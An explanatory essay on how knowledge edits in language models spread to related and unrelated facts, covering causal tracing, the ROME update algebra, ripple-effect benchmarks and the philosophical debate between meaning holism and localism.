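# How Edits to One Concept Spread to Related Concepts in Neural Networks

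## What it means to edit a concept and for the edit to spread

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing what a trained neural network has learned about one thing while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) dates the field to 2020, when a group of researchers set out to correct single mistakes in a network without disturbing its other outputs. Most of the work since then concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Their factual knowledge is limited to their training text, and retraining them from scratch every time the world changes is far too expensive. An edit is any deliberate change to a trained model meant to alter one fact, concept or trait, which is called the edit's target.

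Changing the capital of France in a database is easy because the fact sits in one cell that someone can overwrite. A neural network has no such cells, and the way it stores information instead helps explain why an edit might reach beyond its target.

### Vectors, weights and features

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These pieces are tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that carries general information about the token regardless of context. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so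 the vector after layer $l$ is

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the contribution of attention and $m_l$ that of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the vector into scores for the next token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank". Its starting vector is ambiguous, and if "water", "mud" and "fish" stand nearby, attention shifts it towards the riverbank.

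Weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the vectors passing through it. Training sets them, and they stay fixed from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the layers compute for one prompt, and they don't persist after the model has processed it. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, but researchers mostly study it through the activations. A model's representation of an input or concept is the pattern of activations that encodes it.

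A feature is a property the model has learned to represent. Many researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. For example, if the vector for an input has a large component in the "furriness" direction, the model is representing that input as furry. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained an auxiliary network to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from up to 34 million. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the auxiliary network had learned only from text. Others responded to famous people, countries, or errors in code.

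A model seems to need far more features than its vectors have dimensions. It is usually thought to manage this through superposition, storing features along directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates its neighbours. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that may turn out wrong, and they note that researchers still dispute whether auxiliary networks of this kind recover the features a model actually uses.

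A fact relates one thing to another, so researchers write it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami). A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, with entities as points and relations as labelled links. The distance between two entities is the number of links, or hops, between them. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model "has" a triple by prompting it with the subject and relation and checking whether it produced the object. Researchers use the graph to organize facts, and a model can pass this test without containing anything laid out like a graph.

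### Ways of making an edit

A model whose training text ends in early 2023 will answer that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain. He moved to Inter Miami that summer and was still there in November 2026, when the Argentine sports site 442 published *2026* (2026), a review of his year. A developer can update the model's answer in several ways.

Locate-then-edit methods look for the weights that store the fact and rewrite only those. They typically change the activations one layer at a time to see where the answer changes most, then compute a small correction to a weight matrix there (a rank-one update in ROME, the best-known method). Fine-tuning instead continues the model's training on new text, here sentences that put Messi at Inter Miami, and can change any weight in the network. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) compared how the two affect activations. Locate-then-edit methods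 caused major changes only from the edited layer onwards, while fine-tuning affected a broader range of layers.

The developer can also leave the weights alone and state the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this by putting a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question. The change lasts only while the sentence is in the prompt, and it depends on the model reading the sentence correctly. A model supplied with retrieved documents also has to read them correctly, which Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* as a reason to edit weights instead.

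The remaining option, which suits concepts better than single facts, is to add a feature's direction to the activations during a run, or remove it. One way to estimate the direction is to average the activations over texts that show the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that a vector inserted at one layer carries forward to all later layers because every layer adds to a running total. The effect can be drastic. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature held at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form.

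### What should change when Messi changes team

Getting an edited model to give the new answer to the target question is now easier than getting it to answer other questions correctly. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success score of 99.9 out of 100 for its method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even with the edits applied one after another to the same network. The method's score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged was 75.7.

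| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer after a correct edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which team does Messi play for? | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami |
| Which league does he play in? | Ligue 1 | Major League Soccer |
| Which country does he live in? | France | United States |
| Who is his mother? | her name | the same name |
| For which club has he scored most goals? | Barcelona | Barcelona |
| Which club does some goalkeeper in Norway play for? | the goalkeeper's club | the same club |

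The league and the country are implied changes, which ought to follow if the edit is taken as true. Cohen and colleagues define an edit's ripple effect as the full set of triples that a model must add, alter or delete, and its severity as the size of that set. Messi's transfer is a fairly mild edit. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be severe, since it would change the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome, and many other facts.

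Some changes follow from an edit with certainty, and others are only likely. If a player's club changes, his league follows from the new club, but his country of residence is only very likely to follow, because he can live across a border from his stadium. To write their test questions, Cohen and colleagues had to decide by hand, for each of 54 relations, which other relations depend on it. People therefore judge what an edit implies from their knowledge of the world, not by examining the network.

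Early standards for editing did not allow an edit to change related facts. Besides efficiency, Mazzia and colleagues list three requirements. An edited model should give the new answer to the target question (reliability), give the same answer to rephrasings of that question (generality), and answer everything else as before (locality). Taken literally, locality forbids an edit to Messi's team from changing his league. "Which league does Messi play in?" is not a rephrasing of the team question, so the model should still answer Ligue 1. A method could therefore score perfectly on all three requirements and produce a model that answers Inter Miami for Messi's team and Ligue 1 for his league.

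A collateral change is a change to a fact that the edit gives no reason to alter, such as when the edited model gets Messi's mother wrong or moves the Norwegian goalkeeper to Florida. The edit could easily change the answer to the question about his goals, which should stay the same, because the question contains both Messi's name and the word "club". Collateral change is harder to test for than implied change, because one can list the facts that follow from a transfer, but all other facts should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues tested only facts within two hops of the edit, and they say they did not check whether, for instance, changing the capital of France affects the population of Poland. Baser and colleagues give the example of an edit to a political fact that alters a model's answer about music.

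"Spread" can also refer to the inside of the model. An edit may move the representation of Messi, or of Barcelona, while every answer in the table comes out as it should. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), measured

 this kind of movement for entities that the fine-tuning data never mentioned. Their vectors turned by an average cosine distance of about 11%, and they also shifted relative to one another instead of moving as a block.

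A model's outputs can change without a matching change in its internal representations. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar whose rules they knew completely, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of the rules. In one setting, they kept half the rules. The share of output that used the rules omitted from fine-tuning soon fell from about half to nearly zero. The models' internal encoding of those rules hardly changed while the output settled, and began to drift only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

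Whether a model's answers appear to change also depends on how it is tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on data that was up to three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it looked the same as a copy trained on harmless data. With reasoning switched off, its answers had drifted by 30 percentage points when three-quarters of the training data was harmful.

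### Why an edit can do too little and too much

An editing method that often fails to change facts like the league can also often disturb facts like the mother. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using edits from Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits. On average, the methods made 62.5% of the changes that should have followed and disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

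The arithmetic of a weight edit shows how both can happen. The edited layer works somewhat like a lookup table. The prompt produces a vector $k$, the key, and a weight matrix $W$ turns it into a value $Wk$ that pushes the model towards an answer. The edit adds a correction $\Delta$ to the matrix, so that the key for Messi's team now gives a new value $v$, which leads to "Inter Miami". But the matrix multiplies every other key too. Huang and colleagues split the key of any other fact into a part that lies along the edited key and a remainder at right angles to it, $k' = ak + e$. The output for that other fact then shifts by

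$$\Delta k' = a(v - Wk) + \Delta e$$

The number $a$ depends on how much the two keys overlap, which need not reflect any relation between the facts. The subject's name strongly influences the key, so a question about Messi's mother may well have a key close to the edited one. In that case, much of the push towards "Inter Miami" also applies to that question.

The league question may receive the same push, but a push towards "Inter Miami" does little to produce "Major League Soccer". If the model works out the league from the team each time, it can still answer correctly. If training left a separate association between Messi and Ligue 1, the edit has not rewritten it. A question about the footballer born in Rosario on 24 June 1987 does not contain Messi's name, so its key may overlap very little with the edited one, and the model may still give his old team. Huang and colleagues' measurements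 roughly fit this picture, though they are only correlations. Facts that should have stayed the same broke more often the closer their keys were to the edited one, whereas for facts that should have changed, closeness helped only up to a point.

Correcting a fact is of doubtful value if the correction has damaged other facts that nobody has checked. The stakes are higher for hazardous concepts. Templeton and colleagues found features connected with deception, power-seeking and making bioweapons, but warned against reading much into the mere existence of these features. A developer who suppresses a bioweapons feature needs to know whether the model can still answer ordinary questions about vaccines, and whether the dangerous knowledge is gone. Luo and colleagues' result is a reason not to infer that the knowledge is gone just because the model no longer states it.

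There are three main views of how far to expect an edit to spread. The holist view is that meanings depend on one another, so changing one concept changes the others. The localist view is that a network stores facts and features separately enough for a developer to change one without changing the rest. The interference view is that an edit spreads wherever the network reuses the same parameters or overlapping directions, whether or not the concepts are related.

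## The holist view that each word's meaning depends on the others

Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes a strong form, in which the things that determine what our terms mean are so interconnected that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meaning of every other. Meaning atomism is the opposite view, that each word's meaning is independent of every other word's. Meaning molecularism is an intermediate view, that a word's meaning depends on a fairly small set of other words, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die".

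The encyclopedia uses the word "squirrel" to illustrate how the dependence spreads. Someone who understands the word will infer that a squirrel is an animal, which links "squirrel" to "animal". "Animal" links to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". If a word's meaning consists of links like these, then changing the meaning of "Australia" also changes the meaning of "koala", and the change passes along the chain to "squirrel". Such chains can reach the whole language, because people can also infer that a squirrel is not a building, which links "squirrel" to words about architecture.

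### From Hempel to language models

The view grew out of a debate about evidence. Logical empiricists held that a sentence makes a meaningful claim only if logic and language settle whether it is true or experience could in principle test it. Carl Hempel reviewed this criterion in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950) and said that a statement's meaning lies in "the totality of its logical relationships to all other statements" in the language.

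Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that experience tests statements about the world together, "not individually but only as a corporate body". When an observation contradicts a prediction, a scientist can give up the theory, but can also blame a background assumption, dismiss the observation as a hallucination or, at the extreme, revise the laws of logic. Quine pictured knowledge as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. The image of a web, now associated with this view, comes from *The Web of Belief*, a later book by Quine and J. S. Ullian.

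Quine expected some revisions to affect only part of the system. He wrote that people who re-evaluate one statement must re-evaluate some others, because of the logical connections between them, but that they have wide latitude in choosing which. They also tend to disturb the system as little as possible. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street will probably give up the belief that there are some there, plus a few related beliefs, without changing any beliefs about physics.

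All of this concerns evidence, so a conclusion about meaning requires another premise. As Block explains in *Holism* (1998), that premise is the positivist doctrine that a sentence's meaning is its method of verification. If experience can verify only whole theories, a sentence has no meaning apart from the theory it belongs to.

Later holists started from inference instead. Gilbert Harman identified a word's meaning with its inferential role, which is roughly the set of inferences people draw with it. He wrote in 1973 that what our words mean "depends on everything we believe" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism*). Block, who defends a theory of this kind, points out that physics students learn "force", "mass" and "kinetic energy" together while they solve problems. They do not learn these terms from definitions in words they already understand,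 because no such definitions exist.

Paul Churchland's version most resembles a neural network. He identified a concept with a region in a high-dimensional space. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) describes his example of a space for faces. Each dimension stands for a property such as nose width, each face has its own position, and faces close together should look alike to people.

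The vectors in language models have a holistic character too. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, trace them to the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts. They illustrate it with a toy table of how often three words occur near three others:

| | "wing" | "bark" | "paws" |
|---|---|---|---|
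| "cat" | 2 | 4 | 48 |
| "dog" | 3 | 77 | 50 |
| "bird" | 47 | 10 | 0 |

Each row is a vector. One common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With these numbers, "cat" has a similarity of 0.61 to "dog" and 0.06 to "bird". The row for "cat" records only which other words "cat" appears with, so Grindrod and colleagues class such models as holistic. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) draws a related analogy between certain neural language models and Gottlob Frege's principle that a word has a meaning only in the context of a sentence.

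### The argument from some inferences to all

Holists who start from inference mostly rely on a short argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in three steps:

1. At least some of the inferences people draw with a word belong to its meaning.
2. If any of those inferences belong to its meaning, they all do.
3. Therefore every inference people draw with the word belongs to its meaning.

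Frege gave a familiar argument for the opening premise. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, yet a person can deny that the Morning Star is the Evening Star without self-contradiction, so the two expressions seem to differ in meaning. According to Fodor and Lepore's *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, the holist explains the difference by saying that someone who understands "the Morning Star" is ready to infer that it rises in the morning, and that this inference is part of the expression's meaning.

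Atomists deny that any inference is part of a word's meaning. Most of them hold that "cat" means cat because of a causal relation between cats and uses of the word. This makes it hard to account for mistakes. If someone regularly calls foxes "cats" at dusk, foxes also cause uses of the word, and the atomist has to explain, without appealing to the speaker's other beliefs, why it doesn't mean "cat or fox at dusk". No solution is generally accepted, even among atomists. Causal theories also fit words such as "of" and "unless" badly, because there is nothing to point at for these words.

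Molecularists hold that some but not all inferences belong to a word's meaning. They can say, for example, that the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" belongs to the meaning of "bachelor" but the inference to "dislikes commitment" does not. To draw that line, they seem to need the distinction between analytic statements, which are true solely because of what their words mean, and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on how the world is. Quine's paper is famous mainly for arguing that nobody had managed to draw this distinction. Without it, the holist argues, molecularists have no principled way to decide which inferences belong to a word's meaning.

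The step from "some" to "all" is the weakest part of the argument. Block, although sympathetic to holism, calls the usual defence of this step fallacious. The lack of a principled line between bald men and other men doesn't show that everyone is bald. He adds that the difficulty with analyticity, if it is real, is as bad for holists, who include all inferences in a meaning, as for those who include only a few. If only analytic inferences can make up a meaning, and no inferences are analytic, then no inferences make up meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have become more hopeful about finding a workable version of the analytic-synthetic distinction, though the matter remains controversial.

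People who edit models already make rough distinctions of this sort. Cohen and colleagues, for example, decided by hand which relations depend on which others. Their procedure resembles a molecularist's, although they were sorting facts rather than meanings.

### The instability objection

If every inference counts towards meaning, then every change of belief is also a change of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore have pressed this objection for decades. The holist view has several consequences that are hard to accept, and Block illustrates one with the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon". Suppose someone accepts the sentence and later rejects it. Rejecting it changes what they infer from it, so it no longer means what it did when they accepted it, and strictly speaking they have not changed their mind about anything.

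Holism also makes disagreement hard to explain. *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (Block, 1993) gives an example in which one person infers from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" and another does not. On the holist view, the two mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous", so when one says that rattling snakes are dangerous and the other denies it, they are talking about different claims. Communication is hard to explain too, because two people could mean the same things by their words only if they shared all their beliefs, in which case they would have nothing to tell each other.

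Editing a model raises the same puzzle. A developer who updates Messi's club wants the model to give a new answer to the same question. If strong holism is true, the edit also changes what "Messi" and "team" mean in the model, so the model then answers a slightly different question.

#### Similarity

Harman and Block reply that we should ask how similar two meanings are, not whether they are the same. On their view, the Bernini sentence means nearly the same before and after the change of mind. This sounds right, but it is difficult to say what makes two meanings similar. The obvious measure is the number of beliefs two people share, but they can share the belief that cats make good pets only if they mean the same by "pet", which the holist denies. For some words, people also have few associations in common. A person who has never been to Omaha may share almost none of the associations that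 someone who grew up there has with the name.

Churchland's space seems to avoid the problem, since one can measure the distance between two points without counting beliefs. Fodor and Lepore object that the distance depends on the choice of dimensions. In a space of faces, for example, if one replaces the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, neighbouring faces no longer look alike. The dimensions also need meanings. Fodor and Lepore argue that if "red" gets its meaning from a causal relation to red things, "dog" could get its meaning from a causal relation to dogs, without any space. People with different beliefs may also use different dimensions. One person places Nebraska about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The geometry alone does not determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

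Churchland answered with Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell's mathematical technique for comparing networks that have different numbers of neurons. Fodor and Lepore replied that a dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas a dimension of a semantic space is a property such as heaviness, so showing that two brains are in similar states doesn't show that they have similar thoughts. This reply is relevant whenever someone infers meanings from activations. They imagine someone whose concept of a rock is a point on three scales: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. A second person puts rocks in the same place on those scales but also has a scale for animacy, on which rocks rank higher than turtles. The first space fits inside the second, yet the two people hardly have the same concept of a rock. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*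 also concludes that Laakso and Cottrell's technique cannot solve this problem for Churchland.

Grindrod and colleagues think language models can do better. The models' dimensions do not stand for properties such as redness, so nobody has to explain why those properties were chosen over others. What matters is where words lie relative to one another. If a word has the same hundred nearest neighbours in two models, that is a reason to think both represent it similarly, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. They also measured how far the neighbours shift as the training text grows. This approach handles the choice of dimensions better than the worry about content, because it matches neighbours by their spelling. A holist can't assume that "pet" means the same in both models just because it is spelled the same.

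#### Two kinds of content

Another reply divides a word's meaning into wide content, which is what the word refers to, and narrow content, which is its inferential role. Only narrow content depends on the speaker's other beliefs. Two people may draw different inferences from "Pork chops are better in Memphis than in Portland," but they can still disagree about it because the same facts would make it true for both. A developer who edits a model can then say that "Messi" refers to the same man before and after the edit, and that only the model's beliefs about him have changed.

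Two-factor theories have trouble explaining what ties a word's inferential role to its reference. Fodor and Lepore ask why something could not have the narrow content of "water" and refer to the number four. If inferential role fixes reference, then reference again depends on the word's connections to other words; otherwise, the theory leaves the pairing unexplained.

#### Context

Akeel Bilgrami replies that only some beliefs matter in any one conversation. People hold very different beliefs about sugar, but when someone offers it with coffee, only a few are relevant, such as that it is sweet and has a certain texture. Most people share those beliefs, so they understand each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works less well when two people disagree about the very thing they are discussing. Bilgrami can stipulate that only the beliefs they agree on count,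 but then the contents leave out what best explains their behavior.

### When connected meanings stay the same

These replies start from the idea that a change of belief changes at least part of a word's meaning, and try to limit the damage. A holist can also question that idea. David Lewis, as Block reports, proposed that something can satisfy a definition by fitting most of it. Suppose three inferences, $A$, $B$ and $C$, are central to "if". Then "if" could be whatever satisfies

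$$(A \land B) \lor (A \land C) \lor (B \land C)$$

All three inferences help to determine the meaning, but a speaker can give up one of them and still mean "if".

The general point is about functions. Write $d_w$ for everything that helps to determine what the word $w$ means, and $m_w = f(d_w)$ for the meaning that results. Arguments against atomism and molecularism show at most that a change to one word's determinants changes the determinants of all the others. Strong holism requires more, namely that every $m_w$ changes as well. That follows only if $f$ is one-to-one:

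$$d \neq d' \;\Rightarrow\; f(d) \neq f(d')$$

Many functions depend on an input without changing every time that input does. The median of a list, for example, depends on every number in the list, but one can usually change a number without changing the median.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses coffee mugs to show how a word's meaning can depend on all of a speaker's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. Suppose, roughly following Donald Davidson, that words mean whatever makes as many of a speaker's beliefs true as possible. "Mug" then refers to the set of objects that best fits the speaker's beliefs about mugs. If the speaker comes to believe that their favourite mug is in the study instead of the kitchen, the set stays the same. If meaning works this way, the worries about changing one's mind and about communication largely disappear.

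To establish the one-to-one link, a holist needs a positive theory of how use determines meaning, and refuting rival views does not provide one. A holist who identifies a word's meaning with its whole inferential role gets the link by definition, but must defend the step from saying that some inferences contribute to meaning to saying that all of them do, and must also face the full instability objection.

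### What holism implies for an edited network

Even the strong form of holism does not predict that an edit will change a model's other answers, because it is a claim about what meaning consists in, not about what causes a model's outputs. Block frames the debate as one over which facts about a speaker give their words the meanings they have.

Holists think a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, so it can change without anything happening to the word itself, much as a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child. Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about Messi's team from Barcelona to Inter Miami and leaves every other answer unchanged. A strong holist will still say that the meaning of "Barcelona" has changed slightly, because one of the inferences involving it is different. How far an edit spreads to the model's other answers is therefore not evidence for or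 against holism.

Suppose someone changes one cell in the table of word counts, so that "dog" occurs near "bark" 7 times instead of 77. The similarity between "dog" and "cat" rises from 0.61 to almost 1. If a word's meaning is its position relative to other words, "cat" now means something different. But the row for "cat" is unchanged, so a program that reads only that row will behave exactly as before.

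Holism predicts how edits will spread only when combined with an assumption about how the network works. The network might derive some answers from others, or otherwise keep its answers consistent. In that case, changing Messi's team should also change his league, but not who his mother is. Alternatively, the network might store the connections between concepts in weights that many concepts share, so that changing one concept physically changes others. This assumption predicts that edits will spread, but not that they will change the answers that ought to change. It also doesn't require holism, since an atomist about meaning could accept it.

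Some writers on model editing move from the claim that knowledge is stored across a network to the claim that edits have global effects, without marking the step. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay on the blog site of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, starts from the point that a network's knowledge is spread out and intertwined, with no particular spot for a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location. From this it concludes that an edit reshapes regions of activation space, alters relations between concepts and sometimes shifts wider behaviour, and it describes networks as "more globally connected" than human beliefs. It never mentions holism, and it allows that some edits rewrite only a small region. But distributed storage alone does not imply global effects. Two facts can both use every weight in a matrix and still have keys at right angles, in which case a suitable correction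 for one leaves the output for the other unchanged.

In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) explicitly applied Quine's holism to language models and tested it. Quine placed general scientific facts near the centre of the web of belief, where people are reluctant to revise them. Kim and Thorne predicted that a language model with holistic knowledge would resist revising them too. Each of their 1,709 test items pairs a fact with an observation that contradicts it, such as a young amphibian living on land when the young are supposed to live in water. When the models chose between two explanations, they mostly chose the one that kept the general fact. The GPT models did so about 80% of the time, and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did so 90% of the time.

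When Kim and Thorne asked models which of two statements to revise, the models often chose to revise the fact rather than protect it. GPT-4, for example, preferred to revise the statement that the kidney is in the abdomen over the statement that there was no mistake in the observation. As Flan-T5 models got larger, the share of answers that protected the fact rose from 61% to 83% in the explanation task but fell from 81% to 7% in the revision task. A stable core of protected beliefs should not depend on the form of the question, so these results count against the prediction. The revision task was odd, though, because protecting the fact meant choosing to revise a sentence saying that nothing unusual had happened. The models are also several generations old, and they answered questions about revision while their weights stayed fixed.

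Other researchers have used the web of belief as a standard for editing. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), which cites Quine and Ullian's book, examines how rational belief revision should work in a language model. An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), measures whether changing one of a model's beliefs correctly changes the beliefs that follow from it. It also uses pairs of logically unrelated facts to check that the model treats them as independent.

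## The localist view that one fact or feature can be changed alone

The localist view is an empirical claim about how networks work, and most of the evidence for it comes from their MLP (feed-forward) layers. These layers contain about two-thirds of the weights in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

### MLP layers as memories

An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that its arithmetic is almost identical to that of a key-value memory, a kind of lookup table. If $x$ is the vector that reaches the layer, the output is

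$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each $k_i$ comes from the first matrix and detects a pattern. The function $f$ turns the match between $x$ and $k_i$ into a strength. The layer multiplies the value $v_i$, which comes from the second matrix, by this strength and adds the result to its output. Each pair $(k_i, v_i)$ corresponds to one neuron.

To find out what the keys detect, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 text passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for anything the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled key. For example, a first-layer key responded to text ending in "substitutes", and a last-layer key responded to text about television shows.

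But the neurons were less separate than this suggests. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from that of every individual value. Changing one neuron will therefore usually affect many inputs. The best-known editing methods work instead with directions that combine many neurons.

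### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find which of a model's internal vectors matter for a given fact. They run the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, they record every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model will probably give a wrong answer.
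3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one vector from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carries information the model needs.

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss. Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, over ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the name, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6.

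"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any one of these middle layers could store any fact.

### How ROME writes a new fact

If this account is right, changing one matrix in one middle layer should be enough to change a fact. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this. ROME edits $W$, the second matrix of a single MLP layer, and treats the whole matrix as the memory. A key is now the full vector of neuron strengths that enters $W$, and a value is the vector that comes out.

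Suppose a developer wants to edit a model so that it gives Inter Miami as Messi's team. The developer first finds a key for Messi, $k_*$, by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Lionel Messi" and averaging the vectors that enter $W$ at the last token of the name. This key identifies Messi but not the question about him, because the model processes text from left to right and the name comes before "plays for" or "is the son of".

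The next step, before any weights change, is to find a value $v_*$ that represents the new fact. An optimizer searches for a vector that would make the model complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Inter Miami" if the vector replaced the layer's output at the end of the name. The search also penalizes any change in how the model completes "Lionel Messi is a", so that the model still treats him as a footballer.

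It remains to change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance as possible to older memories. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of those memories and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

They want the matrix $W'$ that fits the old pairs best among all those that satisfy $W'k_* = v_*$. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, adds one term for the constraint, with an unknown vector $L$:

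$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + Lk_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, gives the ROME update:

$$W' = W + L(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The matrix $C$ records how strongly the existing keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of a model's memories, so the developer estimates $C$ from the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produces. Putting the update into $W'k_* = v_*$ then determines $L$:

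$$L = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The numerator is the new value minus the value $W$ previously returned for Messi. The correction is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. They made 7,500 of these edits in GPT-2 XL, each on its own. ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of rephrasings. For neighbouring subjects, which share the old answer, the correct answer was more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%.

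The edits work in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle does not teach it that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, which requires a second edit. This fits the localist view that the two statements are separate memories, but it also means that the model misses an obvious implication of the edited fact.

### What the update does to every other input

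The same algebra shows how far a ROME edit reaches. For an input with any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$W'k - Wk = L\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k)$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the edit adds a multiple of the same vector $L$ for every input, and only the size and sign of that multiple vary. Unless the edit changes nothing, the added vector is zero only when $k_*^\top C^{-1}k = 0$.

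As a numerical example, suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and every key has length 1. The number in brackets is then the cosine between the two keys. Suppose also that the layer outputs only two scores, one for Paris Saint-Germain and one for Inter Miami. Before the edit, Messi's key produces $(4, 0)$, and the developer wants $(0, 4)$, so $L = (-4, 4)$.

| Cosine with $k_*$ | Share of the full shift | Change in the PSG score | Change in the Inter Miami score |
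|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −4 | +4 |
| 0.6 | 60% | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A shift changes an answer only if it is larger than the current answer's lead. If another player's club leads Inter Miami by 2 points, a shift of 2.4 toward Inter Miami changes the answer, but a shift of 0.4 does not. Localists can therefore accept that most edits slightly affect most other inputs, as long as the effects are too small to change an answer.

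In a real model $C$ is not the identity, and the ordinary cosine can be a poor guide to how much of the shift a key receives. Suppose keys have two components and existing keys use the first much more than the second, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Let $k_* = (0.8, 0.6)$. The key $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.8 with $k_*$ but receives only 38% of the shift, because dividing by $C$ shrinks the update along the direction that most keys use. The key $(0.6, -0.8)$ is at right angles to $k_*$ and still receives −69% of the shift. ROME thus limits changes to the outputs for common kinds of input by allowing larger changes for unusual ones.

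Exact right angles between keys are unlikely. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, neuron strengths are never negative, so two keys can be at right angles only if no neuron is active for both. A typical input activates at least 400 of the 4,096 neurons, so two keys should almost always share some. Dividing by $C$ compensates for some of this overlap but does not guarantee a product of zero for any particular fact.

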